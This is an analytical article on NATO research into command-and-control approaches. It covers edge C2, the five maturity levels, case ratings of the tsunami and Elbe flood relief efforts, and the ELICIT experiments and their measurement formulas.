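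The veto means little unless the commander learns of an arrangement in time, understands it and can stop it. If the teams make 60 arrangements an hour and the commander needs three minutes to consider each, the commander could review only a third of them, despite having the right to veto any. Someone reading the log afterwards would find few interventions and couldn't tell whether the commander had approved of the other arrangements or had never looked at them.

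NATO's report uses "positive control" more loosely elsewhere. In its account of the British wargame, a division headquarters achieved greater positive control under the traditional hierarchy, where it kept a firmer hold on the longer-term situation. This use has little to do with letting subordinates make arrangements among themselves.

### Edge C2 and the second break

Edge C2 aims to let the collective self-synchronize. The entities no longer rely on formal procedures to coordinate or collaborate. They need a rich shared understanding, easy access to information, unconstrained interaction and the broadest possible distribution of decision rights.

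Suppose an embankment upstream gives way at three in the morning. The first boat crew to see it warns everyone and starts directing the other boats, because it knows which roads are still dry. By dawn the most urgent question is where to land the injured, so an agency doctor begins to direct both boats and helicopters, and the boat crew follows her lead. Authority has moved from the crew to the doctor without a meeting. Teams form around whatever needs doing, then dissolve, and the links between people change with them.

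The group placed its second gap between collaborative and edge C2. It found the boundaries between the three middle approaches hard to define because those approaches differ in degree. Under each of them, the entities agree on what they are handing over, whether that is a boundary, a set of links or a shared plan. Under edge C2, the allocation emerges as the entities share information and interact, and it may change within an hour.

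A collective therefore can't reach edge C2 just by handing over more rights, because that might only produce a single headquarters running the whole valley. Edge C2 requires every entity to keep the right to decide but to let others decide when those others are better placed. The straight diagonal in the group's drawing doesn't show this change of direction.

The requirements for the last transition do not explain it very well either. NATO's report lists the tasks as developing shared intent, awareness and understanding, but the previous transition already called for common intent and shared understanding. The new capabilities are a secure, robust network that reaches every participant, and doctrine based on "power to the edge", the principles Alberts and Hayes set out in their book of that name. A collective could have the network and still insist that every change go through the agreed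 plan. The decisive step is probably the willingness to let rights move without an agreement, which the report mentions in its discussion of the second gap but leaves out of the list.

The group considered edge C2 necessary for highly dynamic, uncertain and complex situations. It expected edge C2 to be more effective there, possibly with fewer resources, but did not recommend it for every situation. Edge C2 requires a lot of equipment, training and time, and is unnecessary for a stable flood with two clear banks. The group also hypothesized that a collective might find it easier to stay at the edge than to switch to it in an emergency, but said this still needed testing.

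The report contains little about how edge C2 fails. Its dependence on the network is a likely weakness. If the radios fail under de-conflicted C2, each contingent still knows which bank is its own, and under collaborative C2 the teams still have the plan. An edge collective may have neither, and could fall straight back to conflicted C2. People who have worked together for weeks might do better because they could guess what the others were doing, depending on how much of their shared understanding survives without fresh information.

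The name of the approach has also caused some confusion. In the earlier paper, the group called the approach agile C2 and defined it partly as the ability to recognize which approach suits a situation and adopt it. The group later renamed it edge C2 and used "agility" only for a quality on which all the approaches could be compared. The ability to choose between approaches became part of a separate concept, the maturity level. Some of the older meaning remains in the final report, where edge C2 has "inherent C2 agility" and an edge collective can operate in a de-conflicted, coordinated or collaborative manner.

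### When different allocations of rights look alike

According to NATO's report, decision rights in an edge collective remain broadly distributed even when only a few members appear to make the decisions, because the others keep rights that they are not using at the time. The collective may also produce the same patterns of behaviour as the simpler approaches by dividing an area into sectors or following a shared plan, but "these patterns arise from a different set of causes".

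Suppose that for a whole day one officer in the helicopter contingent assigns every boat and aircraft in the valley, and everyone complies. The three entities may have signed an agreement that gives her this right. They may instead be working at the edge, free to decide otherwise but following her because she has the best view of the flood. Or the boat crews may have only the information she sends, and so no basis for doing anything else. A log of her instructions and their movements would be the same in all three cases.

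The differences appear when something goes wrong. She might send a boat to a landing place that its crew can see is under water. A crew bound by the agreement has to ask her to change the instruction or break the agreement. An edge crew goes somewhere better and tells the others, and nobody regards this as disobedience. The crew without other information can see that the landing place is useless but doesn't know where else to go. If she were absent, somebody else would start assigning the boats at the edge, while under the agreement the entities might need to meet and appoint a successor.

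Job titles alone don't show which approach a group uses. SAS-065 had a chair and two co-chairs, but it described itself as largely an edge organization because many of its members took charge of particular studies. The description may well be right, but a reader would want to know what happened when a member and the chair disagreed.

This makes the first dimension harder to apply. It covers the rights that entities actually exercise, but edge C2 depends on rights that most entities are not exercising at any given moment. An analyst who counted only the decisions each entity made that day would see a single decision maker in the valley, whether or not the others were free to overrule her.

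The group's own ratings sometimes had the same problem. It rated one US Army brigade in Iraq at the edge level on all three dimensions, and attributed this to the brigade's better-connected vehicles and its training. Good connections and training make self-synchronization easier, but they don't show which decisions a junior officer could take against a superior's wishes. To find that out, an analyst needs cases in which somebody disagreed, or an exercise that creates such cases. Even an acknowledged right may have lapsed in practice if the boat crews have followed instructions for so long that they no longer know the river well enough to choose a different landing place.

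## Maturity levels and how later NATO groups revised them

A C2 approach is how a collective works at a particular time, and a C2 maturity level describes which approaches the collective can use and how well it chooses and moves between them. When the river in the flooded valley goes down, for example, the two contingents and the relief agency may no longer need a shared plan. They could go back to working on separate banks, which would take much less talking, but they would have to notice that the situation has changed, know how to work the simpler way, and switch without leaving anyone stranded.

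NATO's researchers did not draw this distinction at first. *Heterogeneous C2*, Davis and Huber's annex to the SAS-085 report, traces the idea of a maturity model to software engineering. A 2001 book by Alberts, Hayes and two colleagues then proposed one for network-centric warfare, in which "more mature" simply meant more network-centric. NATO's SAS-065 originally gave its levels the same names as its approaches. People kept confusing the two, so the group numbered the levels and described approaches nearer the edge as "more network-centric" instead.

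### The five levels

Maturity has three components in NATO's final model: the approaches an organization or collective has available, its ability to recognize which one fits the situation, and its ability to adopt that approach. SAS-065 compared the available approaches to tools in a toolkit.

| Level | Approaches available | What it must recognize | Matching NATO operational capability |
|---|---|---|---|
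| 1 | Conflicted | Nothing | Stand-alone (disjointed) operations |
| 2 | De-conflicted | Nothing | De-conflicted operations |
| 3 | De-conflicted, coordinated | Two kinds of situation | Coordinated operations |
| 4 | De-conflicted, coordinated, collaborative | Three kinds of situation | Integrated operations |
| 5 | De-conflicted, coordinated, collaborative, edge | "Emergent" | Transformed (coherent) operations |

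Conflicted C2 appears only at level 1. It is the absence of collective C2, so nobody needs to keep it as an option at higher levels, though a collective at those levels can still fall into it.

The last column lists five capabilities that NATO had set as milestones for network-enabled operations. SAS-065 considered each maturity level adequate for the capability beside it, but only in terms of C2. A level 4 force might still lack the aircraft for an integrated operation.

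A collective at level 1 or 2 has only one approach, so it has no choice to make. At level 3 it must distinguish problems that divide cleanly from problems whose parts affect one another a little. At level 4 it must also recognize problems that it cannot fully divide. Following this pattern, level 5 should require it to recognize four kinds of situation, but SAS-065 instead wrote "emergent" for that level, meaning that the choice of approach arises from how the entities interact. This makes level 5 harder to test. An assessor could give a level 3 collective two exercises and see which approach its leaders chose for each, but at level 5 there may be no identifiable moment of choice.

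Switching becomes more demanding as the number of available approaches grows. With k approaches, there are k(k − 1) possible switches, or 2 at level 3, 6 at level 4 and 12 at level 5. Yet switching is the least developed component in NATO's report. The passage on it explains why an organization might need to change approach, but not how quickly it must do so or how an assessor would recognize a successful change. The report's list of transition requirements covers only moves toward the edge, but moves in the other direction have requirements too. For example, a boat crew that has spent a month deciding for itself where to land would have to get used to asking again.

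An observer therefore cannot infer a collective's maturity level from the approach in use alone. A collective that spends a week in de-conflicted C2 may be at level 2 and know no other way to work, or at level 5 and have correctly judged that the job required nothing more. Observing an approach in use shows at most that the collective has it available.

SAS-065 did not always follow this in its own case studies. The group concluded that the approaches adopted in an operation generally establish the level of maturity achieved. It rated the US Army's Stryker brigades at level 3, with the potential for level 4, based largely on how they had worked in exercises and in Iraq. The rating may be a fair estimate of what the brigades could do, but it is little evidence of whether they would have recognized a situation that called for a different approach.

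### Requisite maturity

A larger toolkit takes money, time and effort, because the members of a collective have to buy compatible equipment, train together, build trust and accept that others will sometimes make decisions that used to be theirs. NATO's report therefore introduces requisite maturity, the level that an organization's missions require. The term came from Reiner Huber, a co-chair of SAS-065, by analogy with "requisite variety", the principle in cybernetics that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. An organization may fail if it is below the requisite level, and going above it means spending money, time and effort on options it doesn't need.

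SAS-065 wrote that if de-confliction were enough for every mission a force might receive, it might not be worth developing level 3. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose moving from level 2 to level 3 costs 10 units a year, the force has one mission a year, and lacking coordinated C2 when a mission requires it causes 100 units of avoidable loss. If one mission in twenty requires it, the expected loss is 5 units a year and the move isn't worth making. If one in five does, the expected loss is 20 units and the move is worth making. In practice, nobody knows how often future missions will require coordinated C2 or can estimate the loss with any confidence. SAS-065 believed that the missions NATO now faced were complex enough to call for the higher levels.

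The group also expected the requirement to change during a mission. Once relief agencies have settled on boundaries and routines that work, they can share less information and hold fewer meetings. If something unexpected happens, they need more of both. A unit trained for the task may also need less help from its partners than an untrained one.

In this discussion SAS-065 slipped back into the older usage when it wrote that requisite maturity might decrease "down to De-Conflicted C2", which is an approach, not a level. The situation requires a simpler approach at that moment, but the collective may still need its other approaches later. It does not become less mature by using a simple approach when that is enough.

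SAS-065 noticed that collectives tend to invest in C2 at the wrong time. Political leaders, the media and the public press for better C2 when lives are in immediate danger, and the pressure fades as the crisis passes. But the reconstruction that follows involves more kinds of organization and may need mature C2 the most. The group suggested that settling for less mature C2 early in the Afghanistan mission may have contributed to the later deterioration. This is a conjecture, because the group also mentioned troop strength, the host government's behaviour and the availability of safe havens, and did not try to separate the effects of these factors.

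### Assessing the tsunami and the Elbe flood

SAS-065 used the model to describe past operations and to plan future ones. For the case studies, at least two people usually read each source document and rated every variable for which they found evidence. They compared their ratings within a small team, then defended them before the whole group. NATO's report recommends starting with decision rights, then moving to interaction, then information.

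The relief effort after the 2004 tsunami shows why an assessor first has to decide what to rate. The group looked mainly at the Indonesian province of Aceh, but a single rating still would not have described the effort. The group divided it into three phases and separated the participants within the first two, which gave six ratings.

| Phase and participants | The three dimensions | Effectiveness of the relief |
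|---|---|---|
| Rescue: local authorities | Collaborative | Conflicted |
| Rescue: military, almost all Indonesian | Coordinated, but information de-conflicted | Coordinated |
| Rescue: others, mostly NGOs | Conflicted | Conflicted |
| Relief: military, now multinational | Collaborative | Coordinated |
| Relief: civilians | Conflicted | Conflicted |
| Reconstruction: all | Coordinated | De-conflicted |

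The names of the approaches serve as grades in the last column, where "conflicted" means the relief was no more effective than the group would expect under conflicted C2.

The ratings in the first row look oddly high. Village leaders worked closely together, as was local tradition, but each locality had few resources and was cut off from the others. SAS-065 called the high ratings "somewhat illusory" because it had measured them within single localities. For the province as a whole, the same facts would suggest something close to conflicted C2.

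To get from these ratings to a maturity level, the assessor has to look across phases for evidence that the collective could change its approach. The military effort went from coordinated to collaborative C2 between the first and second phases, but foreign forces had joined in the meantime, so it was no longer the same collective. The change may reflect only the newcomers' different habits and better equipment, rather than an ability to switch approaches. SAS-065 eventually rated agility across the phases as coordinated for the military and de-conflicted for the civilians, which would correspond roughly to levels 3 and 2.

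The group then compared Aceh with the Elbe flood of 2002. Coordinated C2 had been enough in Germany. Some parts of the Aceh effort also reached coordinated C2, but the relief was neither effective enough nor efficient. SAS-065 concluded that a complex disaster requires more maturity than a simple one. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison supports it only weakly because the disasters differed in many other ways, including how much of the infrastructure survived. The reasoning would also be circular if an assessor decided what level an operation required by looking at whether it succeeded, because the requirement couldn't then explain the success.

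An official commission led by von Kirchbach criticized the long chains of command and slow reporting during the Elbe flood, and recommended a joint headquarters, joint training and more decisions by people close to the scene. SAS-065, in its chapter on applications, took the case to demonstrate the advantages of collaborative C2, although it had elsewhere judged coordinated C2 adequate for the same flood. These judgments can both be true, since the group thought the relief was effective but only moderately efficient. But under the group's own principle of requisite maturity, the case for collaborative C2 then depends on whether it would save more resources than it would take to achieve, and the Elbe application contains no estimate of either amount.

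For planning, NATO's report describes six steps and illustrates them with an imagined earthquake in a developed country. A planner arriving in Aceh soon after the wave might have followed them roughly like this:

1. Define the presumed scenario. Estimate the damage, the number of casualties and refugees, and what the government can still do.
2. Assess the capabilities required. These include food, water, doctors and transport, but also the means to collect and share information.
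3. Assess the forces available, civilian as well as military. The planner would find specialized agencies with no common procedures, and armed forces whose communications with one another were poor.
4. Determine the requisite maturity. For a major earthquake, SAS-065 thought at least coordinated C2 necessary, and Aceh was harder.
5. Design the C2. No central structure was possible in Aceh, so the planner might propose close collaboration between the military headquarters and regular meetings with the agencies on food and housing.
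6. Determine the transition requirements, meaning what the participants lack. This might be anything from a table in an agreed place to a set of video links.

The fourth step determines most of what follows, and it depends on the planner's judgement. SAS-065 listed factors to consider, such as the number and diversity of the actors, the stability of the environment and the familiarity of the situation, but gave no rule for combining them into a level. Two competent planners could therefore follow all six steps and design different operations.

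### Mixed approaches and positions off the diagonal

SAS-065 drew its five approaches along the diagonal of the cube and expected that the members of a collective could move up or down it together. But Davis and Huber report that in its case studies, members of a collective commonly used different approaches and did not necessarily converge over time. In their annex for SAS-085, they treat these differences as something to plan for.

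In their view, whether a common approach is even a sensible ideal depends on how far the partners share objectives and trust one another, and on how much the partners' capabilities differ.

| Differences in capability | Full trust and shared objectives | Partial | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Common approach | Common approach, perhaps | Different approaches |
| Large | Common approach, perhaps | Different approaches | Different approaches |

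A collective can mix approaches across groups of members, functions such as logistics and special operations, phases, and geographic areas. It can also be further along one of the three dimensions than another, which puts it off the diagonal. One reason to combine wide sharing with very narrow decision rights, according to Davis and Huber, is that a tactical action could have bad strategic effects. For instance, national leaders may insist on approving any strike on a mosque, or any return of fire where many civilians are present.

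Davis and Huber rightly say it would be misleading to keep such a force on the diagonal by counting the restrictions as part of the commander's intent and describing all remaining decision rights as broadly delegated. An analyst could describe almost any centralized force as decentralized in the same way, since its members are free to decide whatever nobody has reserved.

They prefer a radar chart to the cube, with one arm for each dimension and a separate outline for each relationship. In their hypothetical case, NATO members work at the edge among themselves and in a more limited way with Ally A and Ally B. The two allies, who may deeply mistrust each other, barely interact. Suppose an analyst numbers the approaches from 1 to 5 and gives these four relationships 5, 2, 2 and 1. The average is 2.5, which describes none of them. It also makes the operation look rather primitive, even though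 NATO may have shown considerable maturity by fitting its approach to each partner.

This separates the sophistication of an approach from the maturity of the organization that chose it more clearly than SAS-065's ratings did, but it leaves the collective without an obvious level. Because the levels from 2 upward are nested, two partners at different levels share only the lower one's approaches, so a level 5 force and a level 2 agency can only de-conflict. If the whole collective had to use one approach, its least mature member would set the limit for everyone. Davis and Huber avoid this by letting each relationship go as far as its own members can, but they acknowledge that collective maturity is then not easy to measure. They favour reporting a range of approaches over a single value.

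### Harmonization among sovereign actors

Some participants object to the term "command and control" before any question of maturity level arises. For their sake, SAS-065 had used "focus and convergence" alongside it. NATO's *Agile Multi-Domain C2* (2018), a presentation of SAS-143's plans, explains that operations across several domains, such as land, air and cyberspace, may involve "sovereign actors" who do not call their own management C2. SAS-143 adopted "harmonization" for both these actors' internal arrangements and their arrangements with others. It kept the old term as well, labelling its subject "MDC2-H", which adds an H for harmonization to multi-domain C2.

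The change is partly diplomatic, but it also affects what an analyst has to describe. For four entities, SAS-143 considered four approaches, one for each entity, and six arrangements, one for each pair. The three dimensions would describe the approaches, but the group had not decided whether to use the same dimensions for the arrangements, modify them or look for something new. SAS-065 had already redefined the dimensions to describe relations between entities, yet this successor group thought the matter was still open.

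SAS-143 also found that researchers lacked a common way to describe situations, which an assessor needs for judging the second component of maturity, whether an organization recognized the fitting approach. Studies describe approaches on the same three dimensions, but each had used its own variables for situations, such as time pressure in one and a degraded network in another. For this reason, NATO's presentation of the work likens the endeavour space, the researchers' term for the set of situations, to "a fluffy cloud". As of 2018, the group had proposed but not yet tested three dimensions for it: how fast a situation changes, how strongly its parts depend on one another, and how tractable it is. Dividing each into high and low gives eight kinds of situation.

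### Whether the ladder leads to edge C2

SAS-065 explicitly denied that every organization should move toward edge C2, though critics could read that advice into a maturity scale with edge C2 at the top. According to NATO's report, the fitting approach depends on circumstances, more maturity "is not always desirable", and nobody should seek maturity as an end in itself. A level 5 organization that divides a simple job by sectors is therefore following the model's recommendations.

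The denial answers the objection as it applies to choosing an approach, but it is less convincing about capability. The same report describes level 5 as "always sought" because that level contains every useful approach, which is hard to reconcile with the later warning that maturity has costs. Level 5 adds only edge C2 to level 4, so an organization that always seeks level 5 must always seek the ability to work at the edge, even if it rarely uses it.

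History also gives some support to the objection. Davis and Huber, one of whom had co-chaired SAS-065, write that edge C2 was often the implicit goal when the work began, and call the original vision of a single approach for all of NATO arguably a "one size fits all" idealization. They say the researchers gave up that vision as the case studies accumulated. The idea of moving toward edge C2 has not disappeared entirely, though. One of SAS-143's preliminary hypotheses was that taking part in a multi-domain operation would move less networked entities away from the cube's near corner, toward more delegation, interaction and access to information.

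The nesting of the levels adds to the impression that an organization ought to climb them. There are 15 possible toolkits that contain at least one of the four approaches above conflicted C2, and the model gives a level to only four of them. An organization that is good at de-confliction and edge C2 but has never learned to run a coordination process has no level. SAS-065 assumed that higher levels include the abilities of the lower ones, which is reasonable for an organization that develops gradually from one to the next. A small special-forces unit might well develop differently. In such cases, a planner would learn more from a list of the approaches the organization has used successfully, with the circumstances of each, than from a level number. The list also would not imply that the organization ought to move up.

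### Adoption

SAS-065 had reported that several member nations were already applying its model. A later group, SAS-104, worked from 2014 to 2017 to spread the ideas of SAS-085 and put them into practice, and its account is more cautious. NATO's *C2 Agility* reports that understanding of the concepts had spread, but that adoption "lags behind". Its abstract says the integration of the theory into existing and future capabilities had only just begun.

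SAS-104 reported that organizations in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia, among others, were trying to put the ideas into practice, and that several countries were investing in ways to assess C2 agility. Its report discusses a British maturity model for headquarters, an assessment tool for the Swedish navy and a course at the Swedish Defence University. The group also described eight new case studies and counted 43 papers, 3 books and 6 courses for officers among its output. Most of this measures how much researchers wrote and taught, and it doesn't show that any commander chose an approach differently as a result.

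The NATO group found that an organization can't become agile during a mission just by deciding to be flexible, because it has to develop several approaches beforehand and practise both using them and switching between them. This might slow adoption, since the practice takes up exercise time that a force could spend on the approach it already uses, and the benefit appears only when a mission changes in a way that the familiar approach can't handle.

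SAS-104 expected the concepts to pass through new doctrine and influence practice "in the near future". Its evidence ends in 2017, and SAS-143's 2018 presentation is about research plans. Neither shows that NATO or any member nation uses the five levels in 2025 or 2026, or that the levels have entered doctrine. Doctrine that only calls for flexible or decentralized command would not be enough to show that the model was adopted, because armies delegated decisions long before it existed. Clearer evidence would be a headquarters that graded itself on the levels, or a plan that specified which approach to use and when to change it.

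## Measuring an organization's position in the space

A headquarters has to establish which C2 approach it uses now before it can grade itself on the maturity levels. The three dimensions are defined without units, so researchers have supplied their own methods. Some read accounts of an operation and choose the approach that fits best, while others calculate a position from counts of decisions, messages and facts.

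### Expert ratings of past operations

NATO's SAS-065 group relied on expert judgement for its case studies. Each team rated twelve variables, using the names of the five approaches as grades. Three define the C2 approach: the decision rights given to the collective, how entities share information (used as a proxy for patterns of interaction), and the information each entity has. The other nine cover the details of interaction, the quality of the C2, and the results of the operation.

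The overall rating is the grade that at least two of the three defining variables received. In a counter-insurgency exercise, for example, the group rated US light infantry brigades as de-conflicted on decision rights and coordinated on the other two variables, so their overall rating was coordinated. This rule can hide how little an organization shares its decision rights. A headquarters that shared information widely and talked constantly with its partners would get a high grade on two variables, and so a high overall rating, even if it gave up no decision rights.

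Ideally, SAS-065 would have reported quantities, such as the percentage of decision rights that entities had given to the collective. Its case-study teams found this nearly impossible and agreed that they could only rank the grades.

The group acknowledged several other limits. The analysis was retrospective, and most of the source documents were not written to evaluate C2, so the teams had to infer a good deal. Reports on the American units in Iraq, for instance, contained little about how those units worked with Iraqi police and local authorities. The coders already knew the model, which might have led them to interpret the evidence in its terms. The template for reporting cases changed during the project, and the group did not update the earlier studies. It called the resulting reports "generally, but not totally, parallel".

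Another weakness is that the group's account of its method gives no measure of agreement between coders. Team members settled their differences by discussion, and the group moved people between teams to discourage groupthink. These practices may well have improved the ratings, but a reader can't tell how often the coders agreed before discussion.

Researchers often report such agreement as Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the proportion of items on which two coders agreed and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. If two coders each rated 60 per cent of items as coordinated and 40 per cent as de-conflicted, they would agree on 52 per cent of items by chance, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If they agreed on 76 per cent, κ would be 0.24/0.48, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

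SAS-065 had one informal check on consistency. It rated the 101st Airborne Division in Iraq much as it had rated the light infantry in the exercise, although the two analyses were months apart. The group considered this "a strong validating result" because the units had similar doctrine, training and equipment. But the coders knew about these similarities and may have expected the ratings to match. The report also gives conflicting accounts of the division's interactions. It says in one passage that the two units did not differ in any of the interaction variables, but in another it puts the division at the edge level for the frequency and continuity of its interactions.

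The group also found that the three defining variables consistently predicted the other nine, and took this as support for the model. But the same team had usually rated all twelve from the same documents, and a coder who had decided that an operation was badly coordinated might have marked it down on all twelve. The finding would be more convincing if one team had rated the C2 approach and another, without seeing those ratings, had rated the results.

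### The ELICIT task

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter chooses the C2 approach in advance and records what people do. Much of the research uses ELICIT, the Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing and Trust, which a US Department of Defense research programme developed. Participants work at networked computers to find out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when the attack will happen.

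The software gives each participant a few facts, called factoids, and more as the trial goes on. Nobody receives enough to solve the whole problem alone. Participants can send factoids to one another, post them on shared websites and retrieve what others have posted. The software logs these actions, along with each attempt to name the attack and the time it took. NATO's SAS-085 group noted that the factoids contain no errors or ambiguities and that the participants collectively have all the information they need, which is rarely the case in real intelligence work.

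Stanton, Walker and Sorensen's *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems* describes the two standard layouts, each with 17 participants. In the hierarchy, one leader oversees four team leaders, each with three team members. One team works on "who", another on "what", and so on, and members can use only their own team's website. The edge layout has no leaders, and everyone can use all four websites. Experimenters randomly assign each participant a layout and a role, which the participant keeps for four trials, each with a new set of factoids.

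These layouts don't correspond exactly to the five approaches. NATO's SAS-065 analysed 37 trials from the United States, Portugal and Singapore, and treated the 18 hierarchies as roughly de-conflicted. It placed the 19 edge teams further along the diagonal of the cube, but couldn't match them to a single approach.

SAS-085 later set up versions of all five approaches by changing the organization and its rules for sharing information. It replaced the human participants with software agents, because a trial with people is expensive and produces only one data point. In abELICIT, a version that Portuguese researchers ran, the definition of success also depended on the approach:

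- Under conflicted and de-conflicted C2, every team leader had to solve the problem.
- Under coordinated C2, only the coordinator had to.
- Under collaborative C2, either the coordinator had to solve all of it or the team leaders had to solve their own parts.
- Under edge C2, a plurality of individuals had to be right about each part.

In this version, therefore, a decision right mostly determines whose answer counts. Nobody has to move a boat or withdraw a platoon on the coordinator's orders, so ELICIT is quite a good setting for studying how information spreads but a rather poor one for studying whether people accept someone else's authority.

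### Formulas for the three axes

SAS-085 wanted to place its simulated organizations in the cube, but the theory didn't specify how to measure the axes, so each of the group's six experiments used quantities that its software could record. Three experiments used versions of ELICIT. The others used IMAGE, a Canadian simulation of an intervention in a failing state; WISE, a British model of land operations; and PANOPEA, an Italian simulation of naval forces fighting pirates. The table gives NATO's published measures, slightly reworded.

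| Experiment | Decision rights | Patterns of interaction | Distribution of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELICIT-IDA | Individuals with decision rights ÷ all individuals | Scaled square root of the number of posts, retrievals and shares | Average percentage of factoids each individual received |
| ELICIT-TRUST | Same | Average number of links used | Same |
| abELICIT | Same | Average network reach of each individual | Average information each individual accessed |
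| IMAGE | Decisions allocated to the collective ÷ all possible decisions | Activities that organizations conducted together ÷ all activities | Normalized difference between what individuals know and the truth |
| WISE | 1 − betweenness centrality | Average of four network measures | Headquarters' situation awareness plus (1 − eigenvector centrality) |
| PANOPEA | Information taken directly by frigates and helicopters | Communications between actors ÷ alerts from intelligence | Alerts successfully received, relative to alerts sent |

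In symbols, the ELICIT-IDA measures are:

r = d/N

p = c√T

i = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)/(N × F)

Here r, p and i are the scores for decision rights, patterns of interaction and distribution of information. N is the number of individuals and d is the number who hold decision rights. T is the number of posts, retrievals and shares, and c is a constant that scales the result. F is the number of factoids in the set, and f₁ to f_N are the numbers of factoids that individuals 1 to N received.

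In an invented hierarchy of 17 people, the leader and the four team leaders hold decision rights, so r = 5/17, or 0.29. The leader receives 45 of the set's 60 factoids, each team leader 30 and each of the twelve members 15. The total is 345, so i = 345/(17 × 60), or 0.34. The 17 people make 144 posts, retrievals and shares. If c is 1/20, then p = 12/20, or 0.60, and the hierarchy is at (0.29, 0.60, 0.34).

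The middle number depends heavily on c, for which the published table gives no value. With c at 1/40, the same people doing the same things would score 0.30. Because of the square root, they would have to quadruple their activity to double their score. Using a square root is reasonable if each extra message matters less than the one before, but the researchers chose it, and it doesn't follow from the definition of the axis.

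The measures of decision rights are even harder to compare, because ELICIT measures how many people hold rights, while IMAGE measures how many decisions the organizations have handed over to the collective. If 17 organizations let one common headquarters make every decision, and each organization counts as one individual, the ELICIT formula gives 1/17, or 0.06, and the IMAGE formula gives 1. The same arrangement is therefore near one end of the axis in ELICIT and at the opposite end in IMAGE. The collective version of the scale had already confused how many rights entities cede with how widely the collective distributes them.

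WISE inferred decision rights from the shape of the communication network, and the PANOPEA entry describes a quantity of information. Neither counted decisions. Such measures may correlate with decision rights in a particular simulation, but this would need a separate check.

The table's description of the IMAGE score for information also can't be quite right. If the score were simply the difference between what people know and the truth, perfectly informed organizations would score zero. The experimenters presumably reversed the scale.

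SAS-085 regarded the variety of measures as an advantage, because findings that hold across several of them should apply more widely. That reasoning is sound if the measures all capture the same thing. It is much less persuasive for decision rights, where two of the formulas can put the same organization at opposite ends of the axis.

### Whether the approaches occupy separate regions

The group then tested whether the five approaches lie in distinct regions of the cube. Only ELICIT-TRUST had all five in the final data, while the other experiments had two to four. The group had dropped two set-ups before the analysis because it judged them too different from the rest. It estimated an average position for each approach, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between the experiments. The table shows the averages NATO published. Their uncertainty is 0.12 or 0.13 for decision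 rights, 0.06 or 0.07 for interaction, and 0.11 or 0.12 for information.

| Dimension | Conflicted | De-conflicted | Coordinated | Collaborative | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| Patterns of interaction | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Distribution of information | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

Two values fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because the model extrapolated them for combinations of approach and experiment that nobody had run. They do not mean that edge organizations gave away more than all their decision rights.

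The five approaches form ten pairs, and all ten differed significantly on decision rights. On interaction, the test found no significant difference between de-conflicted and coordinated C2, or between collaborative and edge C2. On information, it found none among the three simplest approaches. SAS-085 accepted the hypothesis that each approach has its own region because every pair differed on at least one axis.

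The evidence is weaker than it looks. De-conflicted and coordinated C2 differ significantly only on decision rights, and that difference largely reflects how the experimenters configured them. Interaction and information are better tests because they also depended on what the simulated organizations did during each run, but neighbouring approaches often overlapped on these axes.

A difference between averages also doesn't show that two regions are separate. A large enough sample will establish that men are taller than women on average, even though many women are taller than many men. SAS-085 had hundreds of runs, so it could detect fairly small differences between averages. The separate ellipsoids in its drawing of the cube show how precisely it had estimated the averages, not how widely individual runs varied. An analyst who knew only a new organization's position might therefore be unable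 to tell which approach it was using.

Some of the positions also reflect limits in the measures. Under conflicted C2, entities should share no information, but the average score for information is 0.36. The ELICIT measures count everything an individual receives, including factoids from their own team, so a collective can score well above zero even when its teams share nothing with each other. SAS-085 attributed the high positions partly to how it measured information and partly to the extrapolation.

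Edge C2 should have far more interaction than collaborative C2, but the two scores are almost identical. The group called its interaction measures "relatively immature" because they recorded how often entities interacted, but not the quality of the interactions or the entities' willingness to share. A hundred unanswered requests for help would raise some of these scores as much as a hundred useful replies.

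SAS-085 also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out, to measure how strongly the three axes are correlated. This direction was (0.589, 0.585, 0.558), almost exactly the diagonal of the cube, and it accounted for 72.5 per cent of the variation between runs. A second direction accounted for 15.5 per cent and a third for 12 per cent. A single number for progress along the diagonal would therefore preserve most of the information about these organizations. But the experimenters had built them from approaches that the model placed along the diagonal, so the analysis provides little evidence about the rest of the cube.

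### Positions inferred from communication

The psychologist Neville Stanton, Guy Walker and their colleagues in Britain wanted to measure positions from what people do. Their method starts with a grid that has a row and a column for every member of an organization. Each cell records how often one member communicates with another. An analyst can fill in the grid from the organization chart, which shows who is supposed to communicate, or from logs of actual communication. Standard measures from social network analysis then turn the grid into a score for each axis.

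WISE used measures of this kind, such as betweenness centrality, which is the share of shortest paths between other members that run through a given member. In a star-shaped network of five people, four communicate only through the fifth. Every path between the four runs through the person in the middle, whose betweenness is 1, while everyone else's is 0. If the analyst subtracts the most central member's betweenness from 1, the decision-rights score is 0, which suggests complete centralization. When everyone talks directly to everyone else, each member's betweenness is 0 and the score is 1.

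An analyst who averages over all five members of the star gets a betweenness of 0.2 and a score of 0.8, which makes the most centralized network possible look highly decentralized. The entry for WISE in the SAS-085 table doesn't specify whether to average. A more basic problem is that the network looks the same whether the person in the middle is a commander who decides everything or a radio operator who passes on messages and decides nothing.

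Stanton and colleagues first tested their measures on idealized networks. They plotted a chain, a star and two other small networks from experiments of around 1950, plus a hierarchy and a fully connected edge organization. Different types fell into different octants, the eight smaller cubes made by halving each axis. They concluded that the method can distinguish between organizational structures. The test supports this for idealized structures that differ sharply, but it doesn't establish that the method measures decision rights.

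They then analysed logs of ELICIT trials from seven groups of researchers in Singapore, Canada, the United States, Portugal and Britain. All the teams, from every site, were in the same octant of the cube as the star, although in theory the hierarchies and edge teams should have been in opposite corners. The differences between hierarchies and edge teams were small, and some were the opposite of what the theory predicted. At four of the seven sites, the edge teams scored lower on decision rights than the hierarchies, and at the other three there was little difference.

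Stanton and colleagues suggest two reasons. The ELICIT hierarchy has only three layers, so it is already quite similar to a star. The task also has one correct answer, which people can find by combining scattered facts, and sending everything to one person is an efficient way to do this. Edge teams were free to organize themselves and chose a star. The researchers thought a changing problem with no fixed answer might have produced other structures.

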